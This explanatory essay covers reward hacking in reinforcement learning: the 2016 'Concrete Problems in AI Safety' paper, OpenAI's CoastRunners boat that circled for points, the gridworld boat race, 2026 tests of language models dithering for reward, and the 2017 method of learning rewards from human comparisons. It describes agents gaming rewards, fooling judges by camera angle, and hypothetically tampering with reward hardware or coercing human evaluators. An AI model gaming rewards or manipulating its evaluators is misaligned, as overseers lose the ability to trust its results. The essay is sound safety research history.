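# Game and Simulation Exploits at OpenAI and the Case for Learning Rewards from Human Judgment

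## Reward functions and the case against writing them by hand in 2016

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and training makes the behaviour that brought high numbers more frequent. For most of the game-playing and robotics programs of the 2010s, people either wrote the reward function as code or took it from a game's score. The term "hand-written reward" covers both.

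Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at OpenAI saw several of their trained programs collect reward in ways nobody had intended. A boat in a racing game circled for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers have since used these cases to argue that hand-written rewards fail once a goal is complicated, and that programs should learn their rewards from human judgments instead. The main parts of this argument were in print by June 2016, six months before OpenAI described the boat. They relied on an imaginary cleaning robot, a few older engineering stories and some blog essays about how much human attention the approach would need.

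### Reward and return in a small game

A simple example is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at the left end. The program that moves through it is the agent, and the corridor with everything in it is the environment. The agent starts on square 1. At every step it receives an observation (the number of its square) and takes an action (left or right). The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation. In OpenAI's systems the policy was a neural network, a large formula with many settings that training gradually adjusts.

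Reaching the flag on square 5 earns 10 points and ends the game. To get the agent moving in the right direction, the designer has also put a coin worth 1 point on square 2 that reappears each time the agent steps off the square. Researchers call this use of extra rewards reward shaping. Anyone looking at the game can see that the goal is to reach the flag.

Training, however, works on the return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less. The usual formula, as in Stanford's *RL Basics*, multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by the k-th power of a discount factor γ:

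$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ below 1, the total stays finite even in a game that never ends, so long as the individual rewards have a limit.

An agent that walks straight to the flag picks up the coin on its first step and the 10 points on its fourth, for a return of 1 + 10γ³. An agent that shuttles between squares 1 and 2 forever collects a coin on every second step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ²). With γ at 0.9, walking returns 8.29 and shuttling 5.26, so successful training produces an agent that goes to the flag. With γ at 0.99, walking returns 10.70 and shuttling 50.25, so equally successful training produces an agent that never gets past square 2. The designer has changed only γ, which looks like a technical detail, and left every reward the same. Shuttling becomes the better strategy when γ rises above about 0.946, a threshold few designers would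 think to calculate.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the basic concepts, describes the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. More exactly, it is the number the reward function assigns to that state, and the coin example shows how far that number can be from the state's actual value. The agent doesn't need to be cunning to end up shuttling. It moves more or less at random early in training. Training then repeats an update many thousands of times, each time making the sequences that happened to bring a higher return slightly more probable, without reference to what the designer intended.

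For this step OpenAI came to rely on proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and updating the network several times on that experience. Unrestrained updates often ruin a policy, so a clipping rule removes the gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (typically 20 percent) from its old value.

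### Where a flaw can sit

An exploit is a strategy that earns reward through a flaw in the reward function, the simulator or the judge.

The shuttling agent exploits the reward. The game runs exactly as its designer built it, and the points go to the wrong behaviour.

Suppose instead that the designer removes the coin, but a programming error lets an agent that walks left from square 1 reappear on square 5. The reward is now sound, because the agent earns it only by reaching the flag. The fault is in the simulator, which permits a move that no real corridor would allow. With γ at 0.9, that move is worth the full 10 points, while walking right to the flag is worth 7.29.

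Or suppose a person replaces the point count. The person looks at one still picture from each run, taken from square 1 down the length of the corridor, and approves if the agent seems to have reached the flag. An agent that stops on square 4 hides the flag from the camera and appears to have reached it, one step sooner than an agent that actually does. The error here comes from the judge, even if the person is honest and attentive. A judge can also be a reward model, a neural network that researchers train to predict human judgments and then use as the reward.

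All three agents earn high reward without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming, but they need different fixes. Removing the coin stops the shuttling. The leap through the wall requires correcting the simulator's code, although a human judge who notices the leap can also refuse to approve it. Neither fix helps with a bad camera angle. An exploit therefore supports the case for human judgment only to the extent that a person who saw what the judge would see would have marked it down.

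### The cleaning robot and its six temptations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented the argument in the form most later researchers encountered. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain at the time. John Schulman, later the first author of the PPO paper, was the only one of the six authors to list OpenAI as an affiliation, though Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley did a small part of the work at OpenAI. The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design of a machine-learning system. Its running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot.

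The most direct objection to writing rewards by hand is that the writer will leave things out. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and penalize every possible disruption. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives zero weight to everything else, so an agent will accept any amount of damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

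"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats reward hacking as a separate problem, in which the agent meets its objective as written but in some easy way that the designer would reject. The paper traces reward hacking to six causes.

Some goals are only partly observable. A designer who wants a clean office might reward a robot for seeing no mess, since the robot can perceive the office only through its sensors. The robot could then earn the reward by shutting off its cameras. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, some function of the robot's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but they add that this function often involves long, complicated dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use.

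More complicated systems contain more bugs, and an agent may be able to exploit any bug that affects its reward. If the code that computes the reward has a buffer overflow (an error that lets data spill into memory meant for something else), an agent might use it to obtain an enormous score. The training procedure would treat the bug as part of the environment and reward exploiting it like any other way of scoring. In Super Mario, for example, a player can in principle execute arbitrary code from within the game.

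Under "abstract rewards," "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses rewards that depend on things nobody can put into code, such as whether an agent has achieved a conceptual goal. A neural network may have to learn the concept from data, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make the network give a badly wrong answer. If a learned reward has many input dimensions, absurdly high values along just one of them give an agent something to exploit. This warning about learned rewards appeared a year before OpenAI and DeepMind published their method for learning a reward from human comparisons.

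Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and rewards it for using bleach. Bleach use is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It correlated with cleaning in the behaviour the designer had seen, but training also explores new behaviour, such as pouring bleach down the drain, which earns the reward without cleaning anything.

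A feedback loop is a special case of the same failure. If an advertising system rewards clicks and shows popular ads in larger type, a small burst of popularity will make an ad permanently dominant, because the larger type brings more clicks. Clicks then reflect the size of the ads instead of how useful people find them.

The remaining cause, environmental embedding, arises because the reward has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with enough scope for action could tamper with that hardware and give itself any score, a failure researchers call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues find it most worrying when a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

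None of these six causes requires a hand-written reward. A human inspector also sees only part of the office, and the advertising system already took its reward from people's clicks. Together, the causes are an argument against strongly optimizing any imperfect measure, whatever its source. The case against writing rewards by hand is narrower. Designers can't list every side effect to avoid, such as a broken vase, or write code for some of the concepts a reward needs to capture.

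In 2016, there was little evidence for the case against hand-written reward functions, and most of it came from outside reinforcement learning. In the best example, researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds designs by variation and selection, to evolve a circuit that keeps time. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. Amodei and colleagues also mention, without details, learning agents that used glitches to win video games. They anticipate the objection that each case is one designer's mistake and can be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. They answer with their list of causes, arguing that if a few general conditions keep making good objectives hard to choose, competence alone will not remove the problem.

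That answer explains why a good reward is hard to write, but not how often a careful designer with time to test will fail. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that in the relatively simple systems of the day, the problems might not occur, or developers could correct them along the way without much harm. The paper's concern was with more complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods, so in 2016 the argument was largely a forecast.

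### Sampling human judgment and predicting the rest

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketches ten remedies for reward hacking, and learning the reward from human judgment is not prominent among them. The remedies include capping the reward, combining several rewards so that one trick is less likely to satisfy them all, verifying critical code, and planting "trip wires", which are deliberate vulnerabilities that reveal an agent's attempt to cheat. Two others involve people. One would have a second agent search for situations that score well but that a human would label as bad. The other would train a reward function from data in advance and then freeze it so that the agent cannot influence it.

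"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives human judgment a much larger part in its section on a different problem, scalable oversight. Ideally, the cleaning robot would maximize something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. The robot can do well on these proxies without doing what the user wants. The paper proposes using the detailed evaluation on only some examples and having a model estimate the rest.

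In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task), but the researchers still judge it on all of them. Learning only from the episodes with a reward would be very slow, so the designers can train a model on those episodes to predict the reward and apply it to the rest, making some allowance for its lower confidence there. The agent might also request a score where the answer would be most informative. A cleaning robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier and still a useful predictor.

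The agent could also learn when such predictors fail. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's pleased reaction no longer matches the detailed evaluation, so Amodei and colleagues expect the agent to avoid the trick. This works only if the evaluator looks under the rug. They treat thorough human evaluation as the true objective and ask how to make it practical, setting aside the possibility that a thorough evaluator is mistaken. As a test, they propose hiding the reward in 90 percent of episodes of a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, and then moving on to Atari games. They do not report running these experiments.

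According to a footnote, the discussion of semi-supervised learning draws heavily on an informal essay by one of the paper's authors, which appeared on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The blog collected some forty pieces, described as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, carried copies. Three of the pieces contain most of the idea.

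In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers an automated system that must make many fast decisions, such as buying and selling assets. A simple written rule (buy whatever should cost more tomorrow) might fail in ways its author never considered. The asset could be frozen, or buying it could raise legal or ethical problems. Asking about every decision would be too slow, so the system consults a person with a tiny probability, which in the essay's example is 0.001 percent, or one decision in 100,000. Whether or not it consults the person, it acts on a prediction of what they would say. The real consultations supply data for the predictor, and because they are rare, the person can spend hours on each. Christiano acknowledges that the system may predict the person's approval wrongly.

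Arbital's *Efficient feedback* uses the example of a program that answers questions. Its designers could train it to match a database of human answers, but then a good answer that differs from the stored one earns no reward. They could instead have people score the program's own answers, but those answers change as the program learns, so people would have to keep scoring new ones. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the human scores and using its output to train the program, with both trained in parallel. He thought the approach was simple to state but probably hard to make work.

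People also find it difficult to give scores. A rating from 0 to 1 depends on what else the system could have done, and early in training, when every output is bad, the ratings would hardly differ. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano therefore asks people which of two outputs is better. He writes C(a, a′) for the result, which is positive if a is better and negative if a′ is, and trains the system to raise the average of C for its outputs against other samples of its own. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no single output is best. If training converges in that case, it reaches the equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a mixture of outputs that no alternative reliably beats. Christiano thought the most important application was learning a function that predicts which of two outputs a human would prefer, then using its predictions to train the system.

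The Arbital copies of these essays are undated. Christiano last updated the blog's index in February 2016, and Amodei and colleagues cite the blog under the year 2015, so he very probably wrote the essays before *Concrete Problems* came out. His reasons were that goals are hard to state in full and that human time is expensive. None of the three essays mentions an agent that exploited a game.

A predictor of human preferences is itself a learned reward, so the warning about abstract rewards applies to it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that training a network to resist adversarial examples would address only a subset of the possible hacks. Freezing the reward in advance keeps the agent from influencing it, but also prevents later correction, which may create new vulnerabilities. Christiano's parallel training allows correction but requires a steady supply of human feedback. Nobody had yet shown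 whether freezing the reward or continuing to train it was riskier in practice.

Earlier research on human feedback had not seriously tested the question either, judging by the later survey of it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). TAMER, a method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback, but in settings simple enough for an agent to master quickly. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, but with a statistical model in place of the human. Riad Akrour and colleagues collected preferences between whole runs in small tasks. Wilson's and Akrour's groups both built on features that a programmer had coded by hand, so even their learned rewards were partly hand-written.

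## The CoastRunners boat, December 2016

Six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described an imaginary cleaning robot, OpenAI reported a real case. On December 21, 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who was by then at OpenAI, published a short blog post called *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Their agent had learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and collecting points, and it never finished the race.

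### A reward read off the screen

The agent played the game CoastRunners through Universe, a software platform that OpenAI had released earlier that month. According to the launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), an agent on the platform used a computer much as a person does, receiving the pixels on a screen and sending back keystrokes and mouse movements over a remote-desktop connection. Almost any program could therefore serve as a training environment, even if OpenAI had no access to its code. The first release included 1,000 Flash games, small games that run in a web browser. OpenAI hoped that a single agent would eventually apply its experience from one game to the next.

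This design made rewards hard to obtain. With Atari games, researchers could read signs of success from the game's memory. Flash games store that information in too many ways, so OpenAI built a neural network that read the score on the screen and passed it to the agent as its reward. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function. Where the reward was the on-screen score, the agent learned to do whatever the game's makers gave points for.

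Most people would say the goal of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing along the course. Clark and Amodei write that they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games. The assumption is reasonable for human players, since anyone who drives the route will pass the targets. But someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have thought the circling agent was an unusually good racer.

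### Three targets in a lagoon

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets. It timed its circle so that it always reached the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but any points it lost by doing so were too few to make racing the better choice.

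Clark and Amodei claim that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. They also claim that it scored, on average, 20 percent higher than human players.

The comparison with a normal finish shows that the reward was at fault. If even a perfect racer would have scored less than the circling boat, a better training algorithm would only have found the circling strategy more reliably. If finishing had earned more points, the circling would have been a failure of learning, in which the agent settled on one strategy before it found a better one. The 20 percent lead over human players is weaker evidence, because an agent that simply raced better than people might also beat them by that margin.

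The published evidence for both claims is thin. Clark and Amodei give no raw scores, and they don't say how many times they trained the agent, how many people played, or whether those people were trying to score points or win the race. They also don't explain how they calculated the highest score possible with a normal finish. The behaviour itself is easy to believe, since other researchers have reproduced it many times in simpler settings.

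### Why circling can beat racing

A boat that circles can outscore one that finishes the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the race takes 100 seconds, a boat driving the course collects 10 points every second, and the game ends at the finish line. Finishing is then worth 1,000 points. Suppose also that one circle in the lagoon takes 6 seconds and knocks over three targets worth 10 points each, which comes to 5 points per second.

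Racing earns twice as much reward per second as circling, but only until the boat crosses the finish line. Without discounting, the circling boat's total passes the finisher's on its 34th circle, after 204 seconds, and keeps growing for as long as the game allows.

With a discount factor γ for each second, the two returns are:

$$G_{\text{finish}} = 10\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{100}), \qquad G_{\text{circle}} = 30\,(\gamma^{6} + \gamma^{12} + \gamma^{18} + \dots) = \frac{30\,\gamma^{6}}{1-\gamma^{6}}$$

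| Invented example | Finish the race | Circle in the lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 seconds, no discounting | 1,000 | 480 |
| First 10 minutes, no discounting | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| No time limit, γ = 0.99 | 628 | 483 |
| No time limit, γ = 0.999 | 951 | 4,983 |

As with the coin in the corridor, which strategy has the higher return depends on the discount factor, and here the returns are equal at a γ of about 0.993. Ending every game after three minutes would also make the boat race, but a designer who knew about the circling would presumably fix the reward instead.

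### Potential-based shaping

Agents had circled for reward long before 2016. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with an example in which every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward then nets 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each pair of moves earns 1 point, and circling forever earns more than reaching the goal.

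The slides explain a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It states which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the environment. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward must be:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

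To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along any path that starts at s₀ and continues through s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each in the usual way:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This holds if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Without discounting, the potential of the final state has to be zero. The agent's return from a given starting point changes by the same amount whatever it does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too.

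Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment.

In the bicycle example, the fix is a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step back then loses an extra 3 points, so a step forward followed by a step back loses 2 points in total instead of gaining 1.

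The theorem can be applied to CoastRunners by treating finishing the race as the true reward and the points for targets as the addition. If the boat starts at some spot in the lagoon with all three targets standing, circles to knock them over, and returns to the same spot as they reappear, the game is back in its starting state, leaving aside the clock and the other boats. Without discounting, potential-based rewards around such a closed loop must add up to zero, but the target rewards in the invented example add up to 30.

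The target rewards don't qualify as potential-based shaping even with discounting. When γ is below 1, potential-based shaping rewards must total −Φ(s₀) from any starting state s₀, whatever the boat does next. But from the same starting state, a boat that circles through the targets forever collects a positive total, while one that circles in open water collects nothing, so no single value of Φ(s₀) fits both.

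Most of the problem comes from the targets reappearing. If each target gave points only once, every hit would change the state of the game, and the boat could never return to an earlier state to collect the same points again. One-time points would still fail the strict condition, because the agent keeps them after the finish, and they could still lead the boat to take a detour. But they would run out, so the boat could not keep scoring from them indefinitely.

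### Whose score it was

The theorem also appears in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) that includes a well-known retelling of the case. They use the boat to illustrate badly designed reward shaping, writing that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Their mathematics is right, but OpenAI had not written a shaping reward. The points were part of the game, whose makers had designed them for human players, and OpenAI used the score as a proxy for finishing.

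A shaping reward is added to a reward for the goal itself, so if a designer removes it, the agent still earns something for finishing. In CoastRunners, there was no reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed the problem until somebody had written one, and because the platform had access only to pixels, that would probably have meant building a detector for the finish line or for the boat's position on the course.

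The boat is therefore good evidence that an agent optimizing hard for a convenient proxy can score well without achieving the goal. Clark and Amodei draw roughly that conclusion and add that exact goals are often hard to write down. The boat is much weaker evidence on whether a careful person could have written a good reward for this game, because nobody had tried. A reward for progress along the course that subtracted points for driving backwards would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon.

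Within a week, Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, called the example an entertaining and instructive demonstration of reward hacking. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, now lists it as Incident 65, under the title *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*. One set of labels in that entry aptly classes it as a failure of specification. A machine-generated label files it under AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. That label doesn't fit, because the boat maximized exactly the number that OpenAI had trained it to maximize.

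### The boat race on a grid

In November 2017, DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which introduced a set of small test environments. One of them, based on CoastRunners, is a version of the problem small enough to work through by hand. The board is five squares by five. Walls fill the border and the central square, leaving a ring of eight squares as the track. Four squares with clockwise arrows alternate with four plain ones.

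The agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. The intended behaviour is to drive clockwise laps as fast as possible for 100 steps. A second score, which the agent never sees, is its clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement. The agent can also repeatedly earn the 3 points by stepping onto one arrow square and back off it, without making progress around the track.

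The exploit on the grid only ties with driving laps, whereas the one in CoastRunners scored higher than racing as intended. An agent that starts on a plain square and drives laps nets 2 points on its first step, loses 1 on its second, nets 2 on its third, and so on. An agent that steps back and forth on the first arrow receives the same sequence. Both have 50 points after 100 steps, and their discounted returns are equal for any discount factor.

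Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect a high reward, but they dithered instead of completing laps. The paper does not explain why they settled on dithering when the two strategies give the same reward. It is probably because dithering is easier to learn, since the agent has to learn the right action in only two squares instead of eight.

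Leike and colleagues raise the obvious objection that their test is unfair. They ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn reward. They answer that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, because people will sometimes misspecify it. That is sensible, but nothing in the reward favours laps, so the agent needs information from another source, such as human feedback or prior knowledge of what races are for.

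Researchers were still using the grid in 2026, when *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reported that an agent trained only on the visible reward finds the exploit on its own. To get well-behaved agents, the researchers trained them on the hidden score instead, using OpenAI's PPO algorithm.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grid to text and had language models play 50-step games on it. They told the models the available actions but not the goal. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two squares and kept going even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and scored 48 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a sister model without the extended reasoning, scored −9, but 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

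Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. All of them settled on the back-and-forth exploit. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, because the models took the first reward they found and never tried a full lap. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Fifty steps of lapping and fifty steps of moving back and forth both earn at most 25 points, so the visible reward would not have favored laps even if a model had tried them.

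### Three remedies and no published test

Besides taking more care over reward functions, Clark and Amodei suggested three directions for research.

An agent could learn from demonstrations. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the course, so an agent that imitated them would do the same, and nobody would have to specify a reward. OpenAI could already record human play through Universe. It had found recordings useful for giving agents a sensible starting policy before switching to reinforcement learning on the game's own reward. On CoastRunners, that second stage would have reintroduced the problem, because driving in a circle would still have earned more reward than racing.

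People could also evaluate the agent's behaviour, either by judging whole episodes or by sharing control with it. Clark and Amodei thought it possible that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have kept the agent from going around in circles, but they offered no experiment to support this guess.

The last suggestion was transfer learning, in which an agent applies what it learned on some tasks to others. An agent trained on many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. The goal of a racing game is typically to finish the race, so such a reward might favour finishing over the quirks of one game's scoring.

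Clark and Amodei warned that this kind of learned reward could also fail. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. They also repeated the point from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that adversarial examples can corrupt a reward computed by a neural network.

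OpenAI appears never to have published a test of any of the three remedies on CoastRunners. Its next major result on human feedback, announced in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), came from simulated robots and Atari games. The Atari games included Enduro, a racing game, but the announcement does not mention CoastRunners.

Part of the reason may be that Universe did not last. Amodei had seen it as a place to study safety. In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he described training an agent on one Flash racing game and watching how it misbehaved when moved to another. But the platform ran many copies of a game out of sync with one another, which proved very hard to combine with machine learning, and by July 2017 OpenAI was giving the project less emphasis. A notice on the code repository for OpenAI's *Universe* now directs users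 to its successor, OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, which runs classic video games in emulators. It computes rewards from variables in the game's memory, so users no longer depend on the displayed score.

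## Learning a reward from human comparisons, June 2017

When Clark and Amodei described the boat, they guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept it from circling. Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that made it practical to train on such feedback. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. In the experiments they report, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and the agents learned from those choices without receiving a score.

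The paper starts with the examples of a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg. A reward for either would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it isn't clear how anyone would write one. On the danger of settling for a rough formula, Christiano and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. OpenAI gave the same reason in its announcement. So did Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, which cites "Concrete Problems" for background. All three texts rely on this older, general argument, and none mentions the boat by name, although Amodei co-wrote the post about it and almost certainly remembered it.

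Learning from demonstrations, one of the remedies suggested for the boat, would not work for every task. People can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, even if they would recognize good movement. The researchers instead applied the idea from Christiano's earlier essays, in which the agent learns from a model's predictions of human judgment.

### Three processes at once

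The system contains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which Christiano and colleagues call a reward predictor. It takes in what the agent observes and does at each step and puts out a number. Three processes keep the two networks up to date:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
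2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of this behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run at the same time. The agent keeps practising while the person decides, and each new version of the reward model goes straight to the agent. As the agent improves, the person sees new kinds of behaviour, and the reward model learns about those too. This continued feedback matters. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, one agent learned to play endless volleys in the game Pong.

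A clip lasts 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discards "can't tell" answers. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions for Atari were to play the game for five minutes, then pick the clip in which "better things happen". They were to judge only what the clip showed, ignoring how the agent had got there. Each task came with a sentence or two on what counted as good. In the racing game Enduro, that meant passing as many cars as possible and not being passed. The designers therefore still wrote down a goal for the benchmark tasks, but in English, for readers who could fill in the gaps.

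Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with two existing algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) on the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) on the robots. Both adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the researchers expected algorithms of this type to cope better with a reward that changes as the reward model learns. They did not use PPO, which OpenAI published only in July 2017, but later versions of the method did. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, which released open-source code for the method that August, lists PPO among three ready-made agents, and *PEBBLE* (2021) used a reimplementation with PPO as a baseline.

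The researchers also had to remove hints about the goal from the environments. In the usual version of several robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. They replaced this early ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like everything else. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

### From choices to numbers

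A comparison is only a choice between two clips, but the policy needs a number at every step. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip. Call the totals R₁ and R₂. The reward model then implies a probability that the person will prefer clip 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Chess uses a similar method, in which the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If clip 1 has a total of 5 and clip 2 a total of 3, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

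Training runs this backwards. The choices are known, and the rewards have to be found. The reward model's settings change so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits what happened:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. A tie sets both to one half, which pulls the two totals together. In the example, choosing clip 1 adds 0.13 to the loss and choosing clip 2 adds 2.13, so a surprising answer moves the reward model much more than an expected one.

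People also press the wrong key. In the plain formula, the probability of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but a tired contractor makes some mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which turns the 0.88 into 0.84. The adjustment does little to close calls and a lot to clear ones:

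| Difference in total reward | Probability of choosing the better clip | With the 10 percent error rate | Loss if the person picks the other clip | With the 10 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The error rate keeps any single answer from adding more than about 3 to the loss. Without it, one slip on an obvious pair could outweigh dozens of correct answers.

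Comparisons between clips of the same length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because it changes both clips' totals equally. The researchers therefore shifted and scaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The choice of constant could matter a great deal in a game that ends at a goal, since a small bonus for every step would reward the agent for delaying the finish. This problem doesn't arise if episodes never end early.

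Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) find in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most later work on learning rewards from preferences follows the 2017 framework closely, adding techniques that reduce the need for human labels or improve policy training.

### Which clips to ask about

Human time was the scarce resource, so the system tried to select the most informative comparisons. It trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and gave the policy the average of their normalized outputs. To choose the next comparisons, the system drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and had each reward model predict which clip the person would choose. It then sent the person the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

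Christiano and colleagues tested each component of their method by removing it, and on some tasks the system did better with pairs chosen at random than with pairs chosen by disagreement. They call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation.

On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than training the reward model to predict numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. Clips also taught the model more than single frames did, since a person needs a moment to understand either one.

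### Eight robots and seven Atari games

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward. Agents learning from labels couldn't see it, but the researchers could use it to measure how well those agents did. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained directly on the built-in reward. A third group learned from synthetic labels, produced by a program that always chose the clip with more built-in reward.

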